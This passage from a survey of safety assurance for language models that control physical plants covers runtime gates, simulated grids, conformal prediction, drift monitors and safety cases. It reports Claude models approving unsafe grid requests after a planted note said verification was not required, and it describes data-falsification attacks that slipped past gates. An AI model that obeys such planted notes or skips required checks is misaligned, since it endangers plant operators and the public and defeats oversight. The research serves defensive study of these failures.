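No collisions occurred in the reported tests. A check took 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and a three-step plan, and 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and a ten-step plan. GPT-4o could supply at most about 1.5 plans a second, so for short plans the filter was faster than the model. A simpler filter that looked only one step ahead needed less computation, but it had to keep the robot 0.5 metres from obstacles instead of 0.1 and still allowed some collisions.

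The theorem assumes that obstacles stand still, so it does not cover a person walking into the robot's path. It also assumes that the robot senses all obstacles instantly and can brake to a stop within a known number of steps. Finally, it requires a limit on how sharply the robot's motion can change with its state and commands. Hafez and colleagues estimated this limit from the recorded data, so the guarantee could fail on a slippery floor that the recordings did not include.

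### A slow model above a fast controller

In the supervisory role described by Du and Chan, a slow language model adjusts the settings of a fast conventional controller, so the gate needs to check only those settings. Suppose the controller moves the tank level $x$ towards a setpoint $\theta$ at a rate $a(\theta - x)$. The ideal setpoint is 70 percent, and the model's choice is never more than 10 points away from it. Then

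$$\lvert x(t) - 70 \rvert \le e^{-at}\,\lvert x(0) - 70 \rvert + 10.$$

The first term shrinks over time, so the level ends up within 10 points of 70 however erratically the model behaves within its limit. This is a simple case of the argument that Du and Chan call a design template, not a theorem. In their general version, the plant's deviation also grows with the time between calls to the model, because conditions change while the old setting stays in place.

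The template requires a bound on the model's error, and nobody can get one directly from a language model. A gate can impose the bound by rejecting every setpoint outside 60 to 80, much as the safety layer on Joo and Kim's plant enforced its allowed range. In this example, if the level starts below 80, the gate keeps it below 80 whatever the model does.

But the gate limits the distance from 70, not from the best setpoint at the time. If the operator needs the tank at 40 percent to make room for water from another tank, a setpoint of 80 passes the gate but is 40 points too high. More complicated plants can also be stable under each of two settings but become unstable when the model keeps switching between them. Du and Chan found that researchers had hardly analysed such switching.

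### Testing commands on a simulated grid

When a command affects many parts of a plant at once, a gate can test it in a simulation first. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes such a gate for electricity grids. A language model can propose changing a generator's output, opening a line, cutting off some demand or doing nothing. The gate checks that the command is well formed and calculates its effect on a network twin, a simulated copy of the grid in its current state. It releases the command only if the grid stays connected, every line and generator stays within its limits, and the cuts in demand stay within a set limit. Otherwise it takes no action on the grid, lists the limits the command would break, and refers the case to a human or a separately certified controller.

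Rafy tested it on a standard network of 14 connection points and 20 lines. A random program stood in for the language model and made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. A check of the command format stopped none of them, and a filter for suspicious text in the prompts let 210 through. The twin stopped all 421 and took under half a millisecond in 95 percent of cases.

That result shows only that the software applied its own rule correctly, because Rafy used the same simulation to decide which proposals were unsafe. In the more informative test, Rafy gave the real grid different values from the twin. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the gate approved in that test.

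| Difference between grid and twin | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand at each point off by up to this much | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Every line's real rating lower by this much | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand did less damage because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out. Ratings that are all set too high bias every decision in the same direction. The gate blocked no safe commands in either test, so an operator could lower the ratings in the twin as a precaution, though the gate would then refuse some safe commands.

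### When the model and the gate share their evidence

If the tank's level sensor sticks at 60, a gate that uses the same sensor will approve "open" every time. The float switch still prevents the overflow because it does not depend on the sensor.

A second check can lose most of its benefit if it relies on the same evidence as the model. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous command once in 1,000 decisions, and the check misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through about once in a million decisions. If a faulty sensor also causes the model to propose a dangerous command and the check to approve it once in 10,000 decisions, the rate is about a hundred times higher.

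Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured this problem on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. Too much solar power can push the voltage above its limit, 5 percent over the nominal value, so the operator caps the output of each installation. Xia generated 1,654 proposed actions, each a request to raise some of the caps. All of them would bring the highest voltage to just below or just above the limit. A hidden simulation held the true state of the grid, while the gates received only the operator's measurements and records.

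The conventional gate estimates the grid's state, runs statistical tests for bad data and uses a digital twin to predict voltages. With correct data, it approved 3 percent of unsafe requests and rejected 3 percent of safe ones. Xia then let an attacker falsify the data reported by the solar installations, and the gate approved 95 percent of 147 unsafe requests.

Xia's alternative takes readings from four customer electricity meters that the attacker does not control. For each meter $j$, with reading $y_j$ and predicted rise $\Delta \hat v_j$, the gate requires

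$$y_j + \Delta \hat v_j \le V_{\max}.$$

Suppose the voltage limit is 1.050 times nominal, the falsified estimate is 1.030 and the predicted rise is 0.015. The conventional gate calculates 1.045 and approves the change. If the meter reads 1.040, the new gate calculates 1.055 and rejects it. The new gate also applies a quarter or half of the requested change as a trial and compares the actual rise with the predicted one.

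| Gate | Unsafe approved, falsified data | Unsafe approved, wrong wiring records | Safe rejected, correct data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Conventional, limit lowered by 0.5% | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Conventional, limit lowered by 1% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Conventional, asks the same devices again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Independent meters | 3.2% | 28% | 21% |
| Independent meters and trial step | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

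Lowering the limit was a poor substitute for better evidence. A limit 1 percent lower still let through 22 percent of unsafe requests and rejected every safe one. The full independent gate rejected 22 percent of safe requests, which is a substantial drawback, but all of these were within 1 percent of the limit, and the meter check rarely rejected safe requests more than half a percent below it.

The way the gate used the readings mattered too. When Xia added the same four readings to the conventional estimate, the falsified data mostly outweighed them. With both gates tuned to reject about the same share of safe requests, the gate using this estimate approved 32 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 8 percent for the direct check.

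Xia then designed attacks against the independent gate itself. The first got 87 percent of unsafe requests through, because the twin still used the installations' reported output to predict the voltage rise. After Xia changed the twin to use the operator's own caps instead, attacks still got 20 percent through, compared with 78 percent for attacks adapted to the gate with the improved estimate. Most of the violations the independent gate missed were small. It approved only 1.7 percent of requests that would exceed the limit by more than half a percent. Xia's attacker chose from a fixed collection of attacks, so a more inventive attacker might do better.

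The column for wrong wiring records shows that evidence can be independent of one threat but not of another. The records were wrong about which of the grid's three phases, or sets of wires, an installation was connected to. The meters' phase labels came from the same records, so they contained the same errors.

### Would a careful model make the gate unnecessary?

Xia also gave three Claude models tools for reading the meters and let them decide on the requests. Without a gate, the models checked the meters in 89 to 100 percent of cases, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified data led to a violation. The true violation rate could be as high as 2.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This was much better than Xia had expected and suggests that giving a model independent evidence is worthwhile even without a gate.

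But the models could skip the check. When the data included a note that verification was not required, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places. The enforced gate, which does not read such notes, blocked all three. An attacker who persuades a team of agents to issue a bad command, as in NRT-Bench, still has to get that command past the gate.

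Xia also offered the gate to Haiku and Sonnet as a tool. Haiku used it in 93 percent of cases and Sonnet in 100 percent. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because almost all the remaining ones were requests that the gate had wrongly approved. A simple script that never used the tool caused 72 violations when checking was optional and none when it was compulsory, though the gate then approved none of its requests. Compulsory checking therefore adds little while a model is careful to use the gate, but an operator cannot know in advance that the model always will be.

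### Wrong refusals and safe fallbacks

The designers of the F-16 system ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report a pilot's view that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore asked test pilots to dive at the ground and recover when they felt they had to. They used the results to set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

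An operator can accept more wrong refusals when each one does less harm. Lift doors that reopen for no reason are a small nuisance, so their sensors can be very sensitive. In Xia's grid, a wrong refusal wastes some solar power and some of an operator's time. A gate that wrongly blocked a command to open a cooling valve could cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

When a check blocks an action, the system also needs a safe alternative. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) stresses that an alarm alone is not enough and a backup helps only while the system is still controllable. For example, a wheeled robot can stop, and an aeroplane can circle. In *From Detection to Action*, a separate safety system takes over the chemical plant if the language model finds no valid recovery plan within a time limit. Rafy's "do nothing" is safe when the grid is healthy, but not when a line is already overloaded,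 because the line heats further with every minute of delay. The backup also has to be available in time. The customer meters in Xia's gate take minutes to respond, which is fast enough for raising a solar cap but too slow for the tank.

A series of actions can end badly even if each one is safe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most driving filters check for collisions and similar local dangers but don't check whether the vehicle can still complete its route with the energy or time it has left.

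### Voltages, intrusions and diagnoses

A gate works unusually well for voltage limits. The limit is a number, the network equations predict how a command will affect the voltage, a meter can check that prediction, and leaving the cap unchanged does little harm.

None of these advantages apply when a detector misses an intrusion. The dangerous output is then "benign", which leads to no action that a gate could stop. To reject only the wrong "benign" verdicts, the gate would have to detect the attacks that the detector missed, so it would be a second detector with its own errors. If it raised false alarms on 1 percent of benign flows, it would produce roughly 10,000 false alarms per million flows, as in the base-rate example. It would probably also use the same flow records as the first detector. Treating every flow as an attack is not a usable fallback.

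A gate can do more when the detector's output triggers a response. Before a model blocks an address or closes an alarm, a program can check whether the address belongs to a safety controller or the alarm came from one. These checks are exact and take little computation, but they protect the plant only from the detector's responses, not from the intruder.

For a variant classifier, a gate can enforce the rules for combining evidence, such as the 4-point limit on the combined points from a predictor's score and the variant's position. It cannot check whether a label that follows the rules is correct, because no simulation predicts a patient's disease as reliably as network equations predict a voltage, and the correct label may not be known for years. The obvious fallback is to label the variant "uncertain significance", but a main reason for using a model was to reduce the number of variants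 with that label.

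## Keeping a guarantee valid after deployment

A runtime gate keeps working when a provider replaces the language model behind it, but most other guarantees apply to the system as it was when it was tested. They can lapse when the inputs change, the provider updates the model, someone edits the prompt or adds a tool, or an attacker adapts. In the table, "void" means that the evidence no longer supports the claim, though the claim may still be true.

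| Guarantee | Inputs change | Model updated | Prompt or tools change | Attacker adapts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of local robustness | True, but may cover few new inputs | Void | Void | Holds within the proved distance |
| Randomized smoothing | Needs a new certificate for each new input | Void | Void | Holds within the radius |
| Bound for one prompt | Covers only that prompt | Void | Void | Does not cover the attacker's prompts |
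| Bound for a population of prompts | Void | Void | Void | Void |
| Domain certification | Holds | Holds if the guide stays the same | Holds | Holds |
| Model-checked controller | Void if the plant no longer fits its description | Void | Void | Holds only against moves in the description |
| Runtime gate | Void if the plant or sensors change | Holds | Holds | Holds unless the attacker can falsify the gate's data |
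| Calibrated variant scores | Void | Void | Void | Not covered |

Bounds for a population are the easiest to invalidate after deployment. Domain certification is harder to invalidate because its limit on a response does not depend on the large model. If that model is replaced, however, the program must use the new model's actual probabilities when it tests a response.

### Updates that nobody announces

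An operator who rents a model over the internet may not know that it has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists what a provider can alter without touching the model's weights, including hidden instructions, safety classifiers, search tools and the rules that route a request to one model or another. All nine providers it examined offered dated or versioned names for their models, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one described in the safety report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several versions of the model.

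*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 online model services and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model has not changed, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour windows. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. No provider confirmed a change, though one of those contacted replied that it makes changes regularly.

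Hourly checks of this kind would cost about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output. It finds prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely, so even a small change in the model shifts how often each one appears. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a fixed set of prompts and a statistic that, unlike an ordinary confidence bound, stays valid no matter how often the operator checks it.

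An alarm from any of these methods means that something changed, but not necessarily that the model became more dangerous. In a safety-critical application, an operator can avoid most of the problem by running its own copy of an open-weight model.

### Returning a set of answers

A system can also keep to a stated error rate by giving several answers when it is unsure. Conformal prediction does this with any model that assigns scores to answers. Suppose a detector sorts flows into "benign", "probe" and "flood", and the operator wants the returned set to contain the right label at least 80 percent of the time, so the permitted error rate $\alpha$ is 0.2.

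1. Collect labelled flows that the model did not see in training. In this example there are nine.
2. Score each flow as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label. Suppose the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90.
3. With $n$ flows, take the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Here that is position 8, so the threshold is 0.70.
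4. For a new flow, return every label whose score is at most 0.70, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model assigns a new flow a probability of 0.55 for benign, 0.35 for probe and 0.10 for flood, the set is {benign, probe}, and the system can pass the flow to an analyst. If benign has a probability of 0.95, the set is {benign}.

The guarantee comes from counting positions. If the new flow comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its right label is equally likely to take any of the ten places among them. The set misses the right label only if that score takes one of the top two places. In general, with $C(X)$ as the returned set and $Y$ as the right label,

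$$\Pr[\,Y \in C(X)\,] \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction holds for any model, however inaccurate, because a less accurate model returns larger prediction sets. It requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

The 80 percent is an average over all flows, so it may not hold for the flows on which the system acts alone. Suppose half of all flows get a set containing every label, which is always right, and the other half get a single label that is right 60 percent of the time. The overall rate is still 80 percent. The rate can also be low for a rare class. In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li aimed for 95 percent overall, but the sets contained the right label for only 48 percent of one kind of attack. Computing a separate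 threshold for each class raised the lowest rate on that dataset to 98 percent, but also made the sets larger.

In an early use in robotics, *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied conformal prediction to language models that plan a robot's actions. The robot asked a person for help when more than one action remained in the prediction set. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* (Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues, 2025) reviews possible uses in genomics. For a genetic variant, the set {pathogenic, benign} would correspond to "uncertain significance".

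### When the new cases differ

Changing the temperature can break the guarantee even if the flow and the model's weights stay the same. Halving the temperature squares each probability and then rescales them to sum to 1. In the example, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 become about 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, so "Probe" falls below 0.30 and drops out of the set.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured this effect on eight small language models by varying the temperature and the number of bits used to store each weight, which operators often reduce to save memory. The sets were supposed to contain the right answer 90 percent of the time. On a difficult multiple-choice test, they did so 90.2 percent of the time when the settings matched those used to compute the threshold, but only 63.9 percent on average when the settings differed,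 and 50.8 percent in the worst mismatch. On a dataset of phone commands, the average loss was only a few points, so an operator can't predict the loss from the settings alone. Computing a threshold for every possible setting and using the largest one restored the target in nearly all cases, again with larger sets.

Altered traffic weakened the guarantee more. Li calibrated LLaMA3-8B detectors on ordinary flows, then randomly changed the features that an attacker controls. The share of prediction sets containing the right label fell from a target of 95 percent to 85 percent on HIKARI-2021, 39 percent on CIC-IDS-2018 and 9 percent on RT-IoT2022. Recalibrating on flows altered in the same way brought all three back to about 95 percent. But on CIC-IDS-2018, the average set then contained 4.2 of the five possible labels, too many to be useful. The sets were this large because the detector no longer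 ranked the right label near the top, a problem that changing the threshold cannot fix.

Recalibration also assumes the operator knows how the attacker will alter the flows. Li simulated an attacker who tried 20 alterations of each flow and kept the one that most lowered the model's score for the right label. On CIC-IDS-2018, the rate fell to about 87 percent for the recalibrated LLaMA3 detector and to between 76 and 79 percent for Qwen3-8B.

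Li's strongest remedy was to give the model only features that the attacker could not change, either directly or by changing the values they were calculated from. On RT-IoT2022, the same kind of attack then had no effect, while a detector that used all the features almost never returned the right label under attack. The restriction lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic from over 99 percent to between 86 and 92 percent. The guarantee is exact, but only for the assumed attacker. One of the five remaining features was flow duration, which a real attacker could probably lengthen by waiting.

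For robots and vehicles, the shift may come from something measurable, such as traffic density. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) proposes measuring that quantity during operation, generating artificial data to match it, and recalibrating on that data. The method adds a margin for errors in the generated data, so its guarantee depends on that margin being large enough.

### Detecting drift

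The held-out scores can also help detect drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in what they mean. For each new flow, a program computes a p-value, the share of all scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score. With the nine flows from the example, a new score of 0.95 gives a p-value of one in ten. If new flows resemble the old ones, their p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A growing number of small p-values suggests drift. *FIRCE* (2026) uses such signals to decide when to recalibrate or retrain an intrusion detector.

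After deployment, nobody knows the right label yet, so the program has to score the label the model chose. It therefore raises no alarm when the model is confidently wrong, as Li's smoothed detector was on an unfamiliar network. Operators also need people to label a small sample of recent flows at regular intervals.

Waiting for failures is too slow when failures are rare. Suppose an update raises the valve model's rate of dangerous outputs from one in a million to one in 100,000. At one reading a minute, the first dangerous output would come after about ten weeks on average, and a single one could have occurred by chance at the old rate. It's better to count events that happen more often, such as commands the gate rejects.

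### Watching a sequence of outputs

A gate that judges each action separately can miss a rule about several actions, such as one that a valve may open only once. A runtime monitor keeps track of what has already happened. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, describe monitors for language models that need no access to the model's internals. An engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, here

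$$G(\text{open} \rightarrow X\,G\,\neg\text{open}),$$

which means that after any "open" command, there is never another. At each step, a labeler turns the latest input and output into simple facts, such as "open" being true. The monitor then rewrites the rule into whatever the rest of the sequence must satisfy. After the first "open", what remains is $G\,\neg\text{open}$, or "never open again". A second "open" makes the remaining rule false, and the monitor reports a violation along with the steps that led to it. The monitor can also run on old logs as an audit.

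Alamdari and colleagues proved that the monitor's verdicts are correct if the labeler makes no mistakes. Accurate labeling is easy to arrange for a one-word valve command, but much harder for a rule such as "warn the operator clearly". Some rules never produce a violation in finite time. For example, a model required to close the valve eventually could always do so later, so an engineer should set a deadline. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, gives "a drift alarm fires within k steps" as a rule that suits this kind of monitor. A limit on the false alarm rate over the past week requires a more expressive language with arithmetic.

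Alamdari and colleagues compared the monitor with a simpler method, in which a language model reads the log and judges it. They used three text-based simulations in which agents delivered packages, cooked or did science experiments. Small language models that only labelled events for the monitor matched or beat the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help, so their main difficulty was probably with the order and timing of events. In a separate test, smaller models began to fail on a simple "A, and later B" rule when about ten steps separated the two events. Frontier models handled that rule well but got worse on more complex ones.

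The monitor can also act before a violation. At each step it samples possible continuations three steps ahead and counts how many break a rule. If the share is too high, it can choose the best of five new outputs, add the remaining rule to the prompt, or switch to a copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. None of them eliminated violations in general, because each still relies on a language model to comply, so a dangerous command still needs a gate that can block it.

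### Releasing a new version

A model update voids most of the guarantees in the table, so the operator has to test again. Repeated testing makes it more likely that an unreliable version will pass by luck. If 20 successive versions are all slightly too unreliable, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Operators should therefore count every attempt and use fresh test cases rather than the ones developers used to fix the last version.

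In shadow operation, the new version receives live inputs while the old one stays in control, and engineers compare their outputs. This carries almost no risk, but it provides limited evidence. Thirty days at one reading a minute gives 43,200 readings. If none leads to a dangerous output, the true rate of dangerous outputs is below about one in 14,400, at 95 percent confidence and assuming independent readings. That limit is still about 70 times the maximum acceptable rate for the tank with its float switch. Shadow operation also doesn't test how the new version responds to the results of its own decisions. If the new version would have let the tank fill to 97 percent, the old controller closes the valve first, so engineers can't observe what the new version would do at that level.

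Staged release deals with that gap by giving the new version control of one tank, then a few, and then the rest. Each stage needs a limit, set in advance, at which operators return to the old version. For an intrusion detector, the first stage might cover a small part of the network, with the old detector still running alongside the new one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal procedure for planned updates to medical software. It reviews a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan together with the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. In 2026 an international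 forum of device regulators finalised principles for adopting such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

A plan for a variant classifier could allow retraining on new sequences if the developer recalculates the score thresholds and tests them on variants classified since the last version. The plan could not cover an unannounced update by an outside provider, because a manufacturer cannot validate a change it does not know about. How to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI is still under discussion, and the FDA (2026) asked for public comments in August.

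### A safety case for the valve

A safety case is a structured argument that a whole system is safe enough for a particular use. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw one, starts with a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims, and ends each branch with a reference to data or results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

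For the tank, the main claim could be that it overflows at most once in 1,000 years. The system has a gate between the model and the valve, and the float switch backs up the gate. The level can rise by up to ten percentage points before the next command takes full effect, so the gate allows "open" only at readings up to 86%. That normally keeps the level below the float switch, which is at 97%.

| Claim | Evidence |
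| --- | --- |
| A. The gate passes "open" only at readings up to 86, and closes the inlet if no new command arrives. | A check of the gate's program on all 1,001 readings and on a missing command |
| B. Faults that the gate cannot correct, such as a stuck sensor, raise the level to 97 at most once in two years. | Maintenance records from similar tanks |
| C. The float switch fails at most once in 500 demands. | 1,500 test demands on switches of the same type and age, with no failures (95 percent confidence) |
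| D. No fault that raises the level also disables the switch. | An inspection of the design and the installed equipment |
| E. Operators notice when any of these claims stops being true. | A log of refused commands and switch activations, regular sensor checks, and a review after every change to the equipment |

If the claims are true, the tank overflows at most $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{500}$ times a year, or once in 1,000 years. The argument doesn't depend on the language model's error rate, so it still holds after the model is updated. An argument that the tank never runs dry would depend on that error rate, because this gate can close the valve but can't open it.

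If each of the five claims has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true may be as low as 75 percent, because the 5 percent chances of error can add up.

D is the weakest claim. Suppose the float switch closes the same valve that the model controls. If grit jams the valve open, the model, the gate and the switch all fail together. If one in 100 of the faults that raise the level also disables the switch, the tank overflows about once in 167 years instead of once in 1,000. The tests behind C would not reveal this, because they covered only the switch, not this tank's valve. B may also be wrong, but this would soon be clear from the log, since three switch activations in a year is far too many. An error in D could stay hidden until the tank overflows. The plant's owner could strengthen D by giving the switch its own shut-off valve, which would improve the safety case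 more than a better language model would.
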